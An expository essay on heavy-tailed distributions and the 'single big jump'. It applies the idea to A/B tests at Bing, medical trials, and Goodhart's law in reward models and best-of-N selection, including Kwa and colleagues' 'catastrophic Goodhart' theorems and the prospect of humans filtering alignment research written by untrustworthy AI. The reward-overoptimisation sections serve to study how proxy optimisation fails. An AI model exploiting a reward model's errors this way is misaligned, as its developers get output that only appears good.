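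An A/B test shows a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old version. The measured effect is U, the true effect is V, and the sampling error is X. The sampling error is very close to normally distributed because it comes from averages over millions of people. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*) studied such tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

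The 2018 draft *A/B Testing* analyzes 1,466 of 1,505 tests, excluding the rest for engineering or design problems. The average test had about 19 million users. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, and the typical standard error was 0.029%. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036%, but the largest effect was 1.525%, about 50 typical standard errors.

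Azevedo and colleagues modeled the true effects with a Student's t distribution and added normal errors of known size. They estimated α at 1.15, which is close to a Cauchy distribution and far into the range where the variance is infinite. Their estimates for three other short-run measures were between 0.84 and 1.32. For two measures of long-run engagement, the estimates were about 4, so the tail of V depended on the measure even within one product.

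The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors, because a heavy tail in U could come from either the true value or the error. Azevedo and colleagues warn that many results in online testing are flukes. For example, if a test redirects only the treated users to a new page, that page loads more slowly and looks worse than it is. A few large flukes added to normal true effects would look just like a heavy-tailed V. Azevedo and colleagues discarded every test that showed signs of such faults, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out faults that left no trace.

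If the fitted tail is right, measured gains of different sizes should be treated differently. In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues use a standard error of 0.0224% and α = 1.31 to calculate how large a measured gain must be to justify a given launch cost. At that cutoff, the expected true gain equals the cost, which gives the first two rows below. The last row follows from Tweedie's formula. The right-hand column uses a normal distribution for V that roughly matches the mean and variance of the same data.

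| Measured gain | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed V | Expected true gain, normal V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.059% |

The first measured gain is 2.4 standard errors above zero, which passes the usual test of statistical significance, yet less than a fifth of it is likely to be real. Almost all of the 0.15% gain is real. A company that assumed V was normally distributed would overvalue the first idea, and it would undervalue the last by more than half.

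The tail also affects which experiments are worth running. Suppose a company launches only ideas that measure at least 5 standard errors above average. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect is above 7 standard errors. With n users the standard error is σ/√n, so the value of a test is roughly proportional to

∫ v · v^(−(α+1)) dv, from 7σ/√n to infinity, and so to n^((α−1)/2)

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, and each additional user adds less value than the one before. The company should test every idea, with fewer users for each. If α is above 3, a very small test is almost useless because its result can hardly ever overturn the prior. A company with few users should therefore concentrate them on a few ideas. Azevedo and colleagues prove that 3 is the dividing line for very small tests.

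At α = 1.15 the exponent is only 0.075, so halving the number of users in a test reduces its value by about 5%. Under this rule of thumb, running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would raise the total value by 18.4%. The draft's calculation from the fitted model gives 18.49%. According to the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, a later version of the paper puts the gain at 17.05% and attributes 74.8% of Bing's past gains to the top 2% of ideas. The projected gain depends on the additional ideas being as good as those Bing already tests.

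## When one heavy-tailed term takes nearly all, 1964 to 2015

At Bing, the true effects had the heavy tail, so a very large measured gain was almost entirely real. When the error has the heavier tail instead, a very large score is almost entirely error. Both are cases of the single big jump, in which one large term accounts for nearly all of a large sum. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, calls one version of this a "folklore fact", but the first precise theorem dates from 1964.

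### From two terms to many

Čistyakov (1964), in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables*, proved a result about subexponential variables to apply it to branching processes, which model populations whose members reproduce at random. A variable is subexponential if the sum of two independent copies exceeds a large t about twice as often as one copy does. The theorem shows that the sum of n copies then exceeds t about n times as often, for every n, so checking pairs is enough. The converse also holds.

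The ratio for pairs is the probability that the sum of two independent copies of a variable exceeds t, divided by the probability that a single copy does. For positive variables, it can't settle below 2 as t grows, because the sum exceeds t whenever either copy does. Foss and colleagues show that for every heavy-tailed positive variable, the ratio keeps returning close to 2. If it settles at all, it therefore settles at 2, so a heavy-tailed positive variable is subexponential exactly when its tail is regular enough for the ratio to settle.

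When errors can be negative, a ratio of 2 no longer guarantees a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues construct a light-tailed counterexample by shifting a distribution to the left until the average of e^X is 1. For variables that can take either sign, they therefore also require X to be long-tailed, meaning that P(X > t + y)/P(X > t) tends to 1 for every fixed y, as it does for the Pareto.

Multiplying light-tailed factors can produce a heavy-tailed error. A product of n positive factors exceeds t whenever every factor exceeds t^(1/n). If the factors are independent exponentials of rate 1, they all exceed t^(1/n) with probability e^(−n·t^(1/n)). With two factors that is e^(−2√t), which falls more slowly than any exponential. Foss and colleagues show that three normal factors are enough to produce a heavy tail.

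### Why a lighter V keeps its ordinary distribution

Suppose that the error X is subexponential, that V is independent of it, and that V has the lighter tail, in the sense that P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero. Foss and colleagues credit Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke with the result that

P(U > t) ≈ P(X > t)

where ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. V may itself be heavy-tailed. A lognormal V with a Pareto error satisfies the conditions.

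The proof uses a cutoff h that grows with t, but so slowly that P(X > t − h) and P(X > t + h) are both close to P(X > t). For a Pareto error, h = √t will do. For an error with tail function e^(−√t), h has to grow more slowly than √t. With h below t/2, a score above t can come about in three ways:

1. V is at most h. Since V nearly always lies between −h and h, the error must exceed some number between t − h and t + h, which has probability close to P(X > t).
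2. X is at most h. Then V must exceed t − h, and because V has the lighter tail, this is far less likely than X exceeding t − h.
3. Both exceed h. Two copies of X would exceed t in sum with probability close to 2P(X > t), and the cases in which one copy is at most h already account for all of that. Two copies both above h therefore contribute a negligible amount, and so do X and the lighter V.

If V has a maximum, such as 100% when V is the share of tests a program passes, the third case disappears once h exceeds that maximum. The error then only needs to be long-tailed.

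The same argument gives the distribution of V among answers with high scores. An answer with true value v passes the threshold with probability P(X > t − v), which for any fixed v is close to P(X > t) when t is large. Answers of every ordinary quality therefore pass at nearly the same rate, and the distribution of V among those that pass tends to its distribution in the population. Dawid's theorem has the same conclusion for conditioning on an exact score, but its condition on V is stricter. With a Cauchy error, for example, the result for the threshold only requires P(V > t) to fall faster than 1/t. As before, convergence of the average of V needs a further condition.

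The approximation can be good even at moderate scores. If V is standard normal and the error is Pareto with κ = 1 and α = 3, the error exceeds 10 with probability 0.075%, and the score exceeds 10 with probability 0.079%. At a threshold of 100, the two probabilities differ by less than 0.1% in relative terms.

But we can't tell from the limit where the error takes over. If the same error is shrunk to a tenth of its size, so that κ = 0.1, the true value exceeds 3 about 40 times as often as the error does, while the error exceeds 5 about 26 times as often as the true value does. A developer who checked a few hundred answers, with top scores near 3, would find that the best-scoring ones were good. If the developer selected from millions of answers instead, the best-scoring ones would not be good.

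For a power-law error X and a light-tailed V, the tail formula holds even if the two are dependent, a result that Foss and colleagues set as an exercise. If U exceeds t, then either V exceeds εt or X exceeds (1 − ε)t, for any small ε. The first probability falls exponentially, and the second is about (1 − ε)^(−α) times P(X > t). Under dependence, however, V need not keep its ordinary distribution when U is large, since good answers may be the ones with large errors. Dependence between two heavy-tailed terms can even prevent either from dominating the sum. If they are always equal, for example, each supplies half of it. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines conditions under which the dependence is weak enough that a large sum still typically comes from a single big jump.

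### A weighted coin toss between equal tails

When V and X have power-law tails with the same exponent, neither is negligible. If P(V > t) ≈ t^(−2) and P(X > t) ≈ 3t^(−2), then P(U > t) ≈ 4t^(−2), because the tail functions of subexponential terms add. So when U exceeds a high threshold, the large term is V in about a quarter of cases and the error X in the rest.

*The Causal-Noncausal Tail Processes* (Gourieroux, Lu and Robert, 2025) proves the corresponding result for conditioning on an exact score. If the ratio f_V/f_X tends to a constant ξ, then V's share of a large score tends to 1 with probability ξ/(1 + ξ) and to 0 otherwise. Here ξ is 1/3, so the probability that V's share tends to 1 is again 1/4.

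The average of V does not show this. With α = 2, a term that has exceeded t averages 2t, so across all scores above t the average of V is about a quarter of that, or t/2. (At a score of exactly t it is t/4.) The average grows in proportion to the threshold, as it would if V took a fixed share of every score. The median hardly moves, because V is ordinary in three cases out of four. Among high scorers, it settles at the level that two-thirds of the whole population falls below. A person who picks a single top-scoring answer will therefore usually get one of ordinary quality, and would have to pick many to see anything like the average.

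The probability that V is the large term depends on the relative scale of V and the error, and on the tail exponent α. If the error has the same shape as V but s times the scale, this probability is 1/(1 + s^α). For an error with twice the scale, it is 1/3 at α = 1 and 1/9 at α = 3.

If the exponents differ, the term with the smaller one eventually accounts for nearly every jump, but sometimes only at very high scores. If P(V > t) ≈ t^(−2.2) and P(X > t) ≈ t^(−2), for example, V still accounts for about 28% of the jumps at a threshold of 100 and about 6% at a threshold of a million. When the exponents are this close, either term can produce the jump in practice, and the odds shift slowly as the threshold rises.

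With more than two terms, the probability that a given term is the one that makes the sum large is proportional to the constant in front of its tail function. Gourieroux and colleagues apply this to speculative bubbles by treating a price as a weighted sum of independent shocks at different dates. If α = 2 and the weights are 1 on the latest shock, 1/2 on the one before it, 1/4 on the one before that and so on, then a very high price comes from the latest shock 75% of the time and from the one before it 19% of the time. Similarly, when an error has several independent sources, a huge error usually comes from only one of them.

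### The terms that did not jump

By the late 1960s, probabilists knew that one term usually accounts for a very large sum of heavy-tailed terms. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) described the distribution of the other terms in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*. If the sum of n independent subexponential terms with the same distribution exceeds t, then as t grows, the joint distribution of all but the largest term tends to that of n − 1 independent draws from the original distribution. The largest term behaves like a single draw known to exceed t, and it is independent of the rest.

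The smaller terms also keep their ordinary distribution if we know that the sum lies in a short interval just above t, provided that the distribution is regular enough over short intervals, as most distributions in use are. The largest term must then be about t minus the sum of the others, so it fluctuates as much as that sum does. If instead we know only that the sum exceeds t, the largest power-law term is at least (1 + u)t with probability (1 + u)^(−α). It exceeds t by t/(α − 1) on average, so for α = 2 its average size is 2t, the value used above.

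When the terms are light-tailed, a large sum comes from all of them being higher than usual. Suppose, however, that a score adds up 20 rubric items with independent subexponential errors, and that those errors give one answer an extremely high total. One error will account for nearly all of the excess, and the other nineteen will look like those in any other answer. An auditor who rechecks one item at random will miss the cause 95% of the time.

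The total above which one term takes nearly all the excess depends on the number of terms. A sum of many terms with finite variance is close to normal in its middle range, where the terms still share the excess. For terms with mean 0, variance 1 and a power-law tail with α above 2, Armendáriz and Loulakis cite a boundary a little above √((α − 2)·n·log n), beyond which the single big jump applies when n is large. With 100 terms and α = 3, the square root is about 21, or 2.1 standard deviations of the sum. With α = 5, it is about 3.7 standard deviations. Stricter selection can therefore change the source of a high total from many small errors to a single large one.

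### Lehtomaa's two limits

There was still no agreed definition of the principle. Lehtomaa noted that some authors used the name whenever one term dominates the sum, while others kept it for subexponential distributions or their generalisations. Lehtomaa's 2015 note instead examines the split itself. Let V and X be independent and non-negative with the same density f. Given a score of exactly t, V's share Z = V/t has the density

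f_Z(z) = f(tz) · f(t(1 − z)) / ∫₀¹ f(ty) · f(t(1 − y)) dy

Lehtomaa distinguishes two limits as t grows. In one, Z tends to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, which is the single big jump. In the other, Z tends to 1/2.

When log f eventually curves upward, as it does for the Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull densities, the equal-slope rule implies that the even split is a local minimum of the share density. The most likely splits give most of the total to one term. For example, when two Weibull terms with tail function e^(−√t) add up to 25, a split into 1 and 24 is about 8 times as likely as an even one. When they add up to 100, a split into 1 and 99 is about 120 times as likely as an even one.

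The same geometry explains the coin toss and the case where V has the lighter tail. When two log-convex densities differ, one end of the range has an ordinary V and an error near t, and the other has the reverse. The probability at each end depends on which density is larger near t. If their ratio stays constant there, both ends keep some of the probability. If f_V/f_X tends to zero, all the probability shifts in the limit to the end with an ordinary V.

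Foss and colleagues plot how the sum divides between Weibull terms when it equals 10 and when it equals 25. The table extends the comparison to other distributions and a larger sum. It shows how often the larger of two terms with the same distribution supplies more than 90% of the sum.

| Distribution of each term | Sum of 10 | Sum of 25 | Sum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (κ = 1, α = 3) | 78% | 96% | 99.9% |
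| Weibull, tail e^(−√t) | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| Gamma, shape 1/2 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Exponential | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weibull, tail e^(−t²) | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

The second row approaches its limit slowly. A single term of that kind exceeds 100 only about once in 22,000 draws, and even when the sum is 100, the smaller term makes up a tenth or more of it in one case out of eight.

The gamma row shows that an upward curve is not enough to produce a single big jump. For a gamma density proportional to x^(a−1)·e^(−x), the exponential factors multiply to e^(−t) for every split and cancel, which leaves

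f_Z(z) proportional to z^(a−1) · (1 − z)^(a−1)

This is a beta distribution that does not depend on t. With a = 1/2, log f curves upward and lopsided splits are the most likely, but they are just as likely at a score of 10 as at a score of 1,000. With a = 3, an even split is the most likely, but V's share falls between 40% and 60% in only 37% of cases, whatever the score.

Lehtomaa's theorem therefore has a second condition. For every z below 1/2, t times the difference between the tail slopes at tz and t(1 − z) must grow without limit in absolute value as t grows. This product is the rate at which the log density of Z changes with z, so under this condition the share density becomes ever steeper and its mass concentrates at the ends or in the middle. For gamma densities, the product stays constant as t grows.

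It also stays constant for power laws, even though they do produce a single big jump, and Lehtomaa treats them separately. Away from the ends, their share density is proportional to (z(1 − z))^(−(α+1)), and the area under that curve near z = 0 is infinite. As t grows, the density follows this curve closer and closer to the ends, so in the limit all the probability is concentrated there. The gamma's factor z^(a−1) has a finite area near zero, so some probability always remains between the ends.

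Two slips in this literature could mislead a reader. Section 1.3 of Lehtomaa's note appears to swap increasing and decreasing failure rates. The failure rate f(t)/P(X > t) measures how likely a variable that has reached t is to stop just beyond it. For a log-convex density this rate falls, as the Pareto's α/(t + κ) does, but the note says it rises. The note's main results don't depend on this. Gourieroux and colleagues, who credit Lehtomaa with the first proof of the coin toss, give the condition as log-concavity. It should be log-convexity, which puts the likely splits at the ends.

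All of these patterns come from conditioning on the sum. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, instead conditions on the smaller of two identically distributed terms being large, which makes both large. Two heavy-tailed Weibull terms then differ by little relative to their sum. For two Pareto terms, the distribution of their shares is the same at every threshold, and for α = 2 the larger term makes up 61% of the sum on average. One term still dwarfs the other only if the tails are even heavier, as they are for a variable whose logarithm is Cauchy. If an audit confirmed that an answer's quality and error were both extreme, the single big jump would no longer indicate how they compare.

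### A big jump between light tails

The first of Lehtomaa's two light-tailed densities, proportional to e^(−x−√x), gives a single big jump, while the second, proportional to e^(−x+√x), gives an even split. For a given split of t, the factors e^(−v) and e^(−(t−v)) again multiply to e^(−t), so only the square roots matter. Their sum √v + √(t − v) is √t at either end and √(2t) in the middle. With the first density, an end is therefore more likely than the middle by a factor of

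e^((√2 − 1)√t)

and with the second it is less likely by the same factor. At t = 100 the factor is 63. The larger term then supplies more than 90% of the sum in 64% of cases under the first density and in 4% under the second.

These examples are unlikely to appear in real data. Under the first density, a sum of 100 has probability below 10^(−40). The even split under the second density requires still larger sums, since V's share still has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points at a sum of 10,000.

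With the first density, a high score can still be informative about V when one term dominates the sum, unlike with subexponential errors. When V and X both follow this density and X is the large term, the error's density falls almost like e^(−x) near t. This tilts V's distribution by nearly a full factor of e^v, which leaves V with a density proportional to e^(−√v) and raises its average from 0.65 to 6 in the limit. The sum of two such terms also exceeds a large t about 8.8 times as often as one term alone, compared with twice as often for subexponential terms. One term dominating the sum is therefore not enough to make a high score uninformative about V, because the tail slope of the error must also fall towards zero.

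Heavy-tailed distributions need not be subexponential to follow the principle of a single big jump. In *On the structure of a class of distributions*, Xu, Scheutzow and colleagues (2014) study a wider class that Beck and colleagues had defined directly by this principle. They find heavy-tailed members whose tail functions do not stay within constant factors of any subexponential one. They also prove that the principle requires some regularity in the tail of every heavy-tailed member.

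## The result reaches proxies and rewards, 2014 to 2023

Probabilists knew about the single big jump decades before anyone applied it to proxies, and those who applied it mostly started again from the normal distribution. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2014) asked why the tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but not the best, and why the richest people are clever but not the cleverest. In the toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normal and equally important. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, while the most conscientious of the 10 will be only about 1.5 above. Their totals are about 6 and 5.5, so the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

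This claim is about rankings, not averages. By a formula that one of Lewis's readers supplied, if V and X are normal with equal variances, the higher-scoring of two answers is truly better 75% of the time. As the number of answers grows, the chance that the top scorer is the best answer falls towards zero, even though the top scorer's average V keeps rising. Lewis therefore advised people to keep choosing the top scorer, but with less confidence that it was the best.

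Lewis assumed that a scatter plot of the two variables looks roughly like an ellipse, and guessed in a note that any outline that bulges outward would also work. The guess is good, and its condition excludes heavy tails. On a plot of V against X, all the cases with score t lie on a straight line, and the likeliest split is where that line touches the highest contour of probability. Normal contours bulge outward, so the line touches them somewhere in the middle. For densities like e^(−|x|^β) with β below 1, the contours bend inward and come to points on the axes, and the line touches them at those points. Another reader tried adding standard normal noise to 1,000 Cauchy values. The largest of 1,000 Cauchy values is typically around 460, so the noise almost never changes which one ranks first.

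Lewis also made a mistake that is easy to repeat. The post says that if the predictor explains half the variance of the outcome, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor should be 2 above the mean on the outcome. The correct figure is 2.8, because the expected outcome scales with the correlation (√0.5, or 0.71), not its square. The factor of one half is correct for V and U in their own units, where equal variances give an even split.

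Manheim and Garrabrant cited Lewis for what they called regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the goal plus normal noise. They assumed nothing about the tail of the goal, and they overstated the effect when they wrote that it "cannot be avoided" because any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. By Tweedie's formula, the expected size of a normal error at a high score depends on the tail of V, and if V is Cauchy, the expected error shrinks to zero as the score rises. Normal noise also makes their model mild, because average V then grows without limit as the score rises for any V that has a finite average and no maximum.

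### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues proved a version of the normal split for reward models in an appendix. They take V to be normal and the error to be independent of it. The error must itself be normal or else stay within some distance δ of its average. Then

E[V | U = t] = E[V] + (t − E[U]) · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) + ε

where ε is zero for a normal error and, for a bounded one, becomes negligible next to σ_X² as δ shrinks.

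The bounded case is the new part. A small error means that V must be close to t, so only the density of V near t matters. With both terms measured from their averages, a first-order expansion of that density gives

E[V | U = t] ≈ t + σ_X² · f_V′(t)/f_V(t) = t · (1 − σ_X²/σ_V²)

This agrees with the variance formula when σ_X² is small. It is also Tweedie's formula with the density of V in place of the density of U.

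The proof holds the score fixed and lets the errors shrink. It doesn't cover a rising score with a fixed error distribution, where the identity can be very inaccurate. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is uniform between −1 and 1, with variance 1/3. At a score of 10, the variance formula gives an expected V of 7.5. But the error is at most 1, so V must be at least 9, and its average is about 9.1. When errors are bounded, the identity underestimates V at the highest scores.

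Gao and colleagues reasoned that if regressional Goodhart is the only kind present, true reward should always rise with proxy reward, but in their experiments true reward eventually fell. They inferred that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was present, and they thought the second explanation was the main one.

### Trials of unknown precision

Neyman (2023) approached heavy-tailed errors through an example about medical trials. In *How much do you believe your results?*, a research director runs 2,000 trials of health interventions whose true quality V is standard normal. If every trial adds a standard normal error, the director should estimate V as half of each result. Neyman then gives half of the trials an error with standard deviation 3. For those trials, the estimate falls to a tenth of the result, so a result of 10 points gives an estimated quality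 of only 1.

A director who knows which trials are noisy can mostly ignore the noisy ones. Estimated quality varies more among the precise trials (standard deviation 0.71) than among the noisy ones (0.32), so the ten best estimates will almost certainly all come from precise trials. If the director ranked the trials by raw result instead, nearly all of the top ten would be noisy.

Suppose nobody knows which trials are precise. Expected quality rises to 0.64 at a result of 2.6, falls to 0.52 at a result of 4.5, and then rises again by about 0.1 per point. It falls in the middle range because precise trials rarely produce a result as high as 4, so a higher result there mainly indicates that the trial was imprecise. The error distribution is a mixture of two normals. It has a light tail but is not log-concave, so Efron's theorem does not rule out the dip.

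In Neyman's last version, the noise level varies across trials, following a lognormal distribution that is mostly between 1 and 3 but has no upper limit, which makes the error heavy-tailed. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and declines as results rise beyond that. A quality of 0.57 is only at the 72nd percentile, so no result can raise an intervention's expected quality into the top quarter.

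How far this applies to real trials depends on whether quality is normally distributed. One of Neyman's readers cited an analysis of more than 20,000 effects from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. A Cauchy distribution fitted the effects well once each was divided by its standard error. If true effects are that heavy-tailed, very large results should be discounted only a little. Another reader simulated various distributions and concluded that results can usually be taken at face value if the signal is at least twice as large as the noise, but Neyman's noise is mostly larger than the signal. Outside medicine, *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) makes the same point with A/B tests. A measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, while a gain of 50% with the same margin suggests that someone set up the test wrongly.

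### The theorem for heavy-tailed error

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, two AI safety researchers, turned these examples into general theorems in 2023 and published them the next year with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. They had not found the results in the literature, although Dawid had proved a close relative for exact conditioning fifty years earlier. (Their joint paper also has theorems on KL penalties, which discourage a model from drifting away from its starting point in training.) For heavy-tailed errors that are independent of V, Kwa and colleagues have three conditions:

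1. V has a finite average.
2. X is subexponential.
3. For some p above 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so selecting for an extremely high score gives about the same average true value as not selecting at all. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof starts from the density of V under threshold conditioning, f_V(v) · P(X > t − v), and divides it by P(X > t):

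E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v · f_V(v) · Q(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) · Q(v) dv, with Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t)

Q(v) is the factor by which a true value of v, compared with a true value of 0, improves the chance of passing. If Q were 1 everywhere, the ratio would equal E[V]. The task is to show that the departures from 1 don't matter in the limit. The slowly growing cutoff h from the proof of the single big jump, which keeps P(X > t ± h) close to P(X > t), divides the range of V into four regions:

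| Region | Why it does not move the average |
|---|---|
| V below −h | V is rarely this low, and Q is at most 1 |
| V between −h and h | Q is close to 1 throughout |
| V between h and t − h | V and the error would both have to be fairly large, which is unlikely when tails are heavy |
| V above t − h | V would have to make the jump itself, and the error does so far more often |

The last two regions need care, because a rare case with a huge V can still move an average. The quantity to control is the part of V's average that comes from values above z:

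w(z) = z · P(V > z) + ∫ P(V > s) ds, from z to infinity

The third condition implies that P(V > z) is below z^(−p) · P(X > z) for large enough z. The first term of w is then below z^(1−p) · P(X > z), and the second is below that bound divided by p − 1. Since p exceeds 1, both terms become negligible relative to P(X > z) as z grows.

When V is above t − h, Q is at most 1/P(X > t), so this region contributes at most w(t − h)/P(X > t), which tends to zero. When V is between h and t − h, we can treat w as the tail function of a quantity with a lighter tail than X. This region's contribution then also tends to zero, by the argument that two such terms rarely exceed h together. The denominator tends to 1 for the same reasons.

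The published appendix handles the third region differently, and its argument has a gap. It replaces every v in that region with the upper limit t. The resulting bound is too loose when h grows slowly, because P(V > h) may then be much larger than 1/t. The theorem still holds, because weighting each v by its own size, as w does, closes the gap.

A heavy-tailed error alone would not be enough to keep average V near 0 at high thresholds. Suppose the error equals 2^n with probability 2/3^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and V is standard normal. The error's tail falls roughly like a power of the threshold t, but in steps. Each time t passes a power of 2, average V climbs from near 0 to about 0.44 and drops back, however high t goes. Like Dawid's theorem, this theorem holds with V and the error exchanged.

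### Typical and average outcomes

The third condition asks for more than a lighter tail. A lighter tail ensures that the error supplies almost every jump, but the average also depends on how large V is in the few cases where V jumps. Take P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t above 1, and give V the same kind of tail with exponent a. At a threshold of 10,000:

| Exponent a | Ordinary average of V | Chance that V supplied the jump | Average V above the threshold | Median V above the threshold |
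|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 1 in a million | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 in 100 | 170 | 1.3 |

For a = 3, the jump comes from V with probability about 1/t, and in those cases V averages 1.5t. These cases therefore add 1.5 to the average at every high threshold. The average of V approaches 3, twice its ordinary level, even though the jump almost surely came from the error. The ratio in the third condition is t^(p−1), which tends to 0 only for p below 1, so this case correctly falls outside the theorem.

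For a = 2.5, the probability that a high scorer has an exceptional V is about 1/√t, and such cases add about 1.7√t to average V. As t grows, average V therefore increases without limit, even though that probability approaches zero.

Which of the two figures matters depends on how people use the high scorers. Someone who acts on one top-scoring answer will get an ordinary answer in all three rows, except for a 1% chance of something better in the last. A fund that backs thousands of top-scoring projects and collects the total return would gain a lot from its selection in the last row and nothing in the first. Catastrophic Goodhart, as the theorem defines it, concerns cases like the fund's, where the total return matters.

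### The theorem for light-tailed error

The companion theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies when P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, where X is the error. This holds for a normal error. If the true value V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t], the average true value when the proxy score U exceeds t, grows without limit as t grows.

The proof is short. Pick any level c, and compare the answers with V below c to those with V above c + 1. The first kind needs an error of more than t − c to pass the threshold. The second kind passes whenever the error exceeds t − c − 1. Among the answers that pass, the ratio of the first kind to the second is therefore at most

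P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1) · 1/P(V > c + 1)

The first factor tends to 0 and the second is constant, so the share of answers with V below c tends to 0. Their effect on the average also tends to 0, because their own average V is no lower than that of all answers below c. Average V therefore ends up at c or higher, and this holds for any c because c was arbitrary.

This extends the main consequence of Gao and colleagues' identity from a normal V to almost any V. The tail of V can be arbitrarily light, provided V has no upper bound. Any other fixed step size would work in place of 1, which matters for errors that take widely spaced values, such as 100 times a Poisson count. But the theorem does not establish how quickly true value grows with the score. In the earlier example with a normal error and a V whose density falls like e^(−v⁴), a true value of 2 already needed a score of 34. When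 Thomas and Kwa first presented the results, they said that one can go "full speed ahead" if the error is light-tailed. That holds in the limit, but with a finite budget, almost all of the gain from further selection may be error.

### Between the two theorems

Neither theorem covers an exponential error of rate b. The light-tailed theorem assumes that the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, and for any subexponential error the ratio tends to 1, but for an exponential error it equals e^(−b) at every t. The exponential is light-tailed under the usual definition, so a light tail alone does not guarantee that V keeps growing.

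If V is normal with average 0, one formula covers both theorems and the gap. A normal density satisfies v · f_V(v) = −σ_V² · f_V′(v). Put this into the numerator ∫ v · f_V(v) · P(X > t − v) dv and integrate by parts. The derivative moves over to the tail function of the error and turns it into a density, so the numerator becomes σ_V² · f_U(t). Dividing by P(U > t) gives

E[V | U > t] = σ_V² · f_U(t)/P(U > t)

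The fraction on the right is the failure rate of the proxy score. For a standard normal V:

| Error | Average V above 3 | Average V above 10 | Average V above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 1.8 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pareto (κ = 1, α = 3) | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With an exponential error, the failure rate of U tends to b, which gives the same ceiling of b · σ_V² as the exponential tilt. The ceiling here is 1 for an error with mean 1, and 10 for an error with mean 0.1. Varying b can put the ceiling anywhere between the two extremes the theorems describe. At a threshold of 3, average V is slightly higher with the Pareto error than with the exponential one, so a developer who compared the two only at moderate scores would draw the wrong conclusion about high ones.

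### Never worse than random

Neither theorem allows average V to end up below its ordinary level, because threshold conditioning never lowers it when the error is independent. To prove this, fix the error at some value x. An answer then passes if V exceeds t − x, and the average of V above any cutoff is at least its overall average. Because V is independent of the error, this holds for every x:

E[V | V > t − x] ≥ E[V]

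Averaging over the errors of the answers that pass gives E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V]. The argument requires no assumptions about the tails.

In best-of-N, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the answers that would score higher. Best-of-N is therefore threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold. If scores have no maximum, this threshold passes every fixed level as N grows, so the limits in both theorems also hold for best-of-N.

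Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulation, giving V twice the standard deviation of the error and using N up to 65,536. With normal errors, V kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, V peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of the six combinations of distributions. In the sixth, V peaked near the top of the range of N. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail falls only like 1/√t, V never rose clearly above its ordinary level. The decline can therefore begin at sample sizes people use in practice, even when true value makes up 80% of the variance in the score.

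One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because of this guarantee. The reader wrote that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that hard optimisation does no harm even in the worst case. The reader would have kept the word for outcomes far below average.

The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill entirely while learning another. Such a network does no worse than chance at the old task. They agreed that losses below the ordinary level may be the more important problem, but modeling them requires specifying how the error depends on V, and they could find no simple assumption for this. They also questioned how reassuring the baseline is. If alignment training adds nothing to a base model, the model remains unaligned, and for a superintelligent system a random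 outcome could itself be a disaster.

The reply is right about the baseline, since "no worse than random" is only as good as the population one starts from. The reader was right about the word "catastrophic", which now has several meanings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves it for an expected true value that falls to minus infinity, which independence rules out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds no severe catastrophic Goodhart in best-of-N because the selected reward can grow only so fast with N, but that limit doesn't keep V above its ordinary average.

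### AI-written alignment research

Some researchers hope to have untrustworthy AI systems write research on AI alignment, with people picking out the good work. Thomas and Kwa had this use in mind. Whether it can succeed depends partly on how much easier it is to judge a proposal than to produce one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about this.

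In Thomas and Kwa's model, someone draws random documents of 10,000 bits, about 1,250 characters, and keeps one that a human rates very highly. V is the true quality of the plan in the document, U is the human's rating and X is the rating error. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, the theorem for heavy-tailed error implies that under strong enough selection the chosen plan is on average no better than a random document, which is gibberish. If V is heavy-tailed, the method can still work with a heavy-tailed X, but not if X's tail is much heavier than V's.

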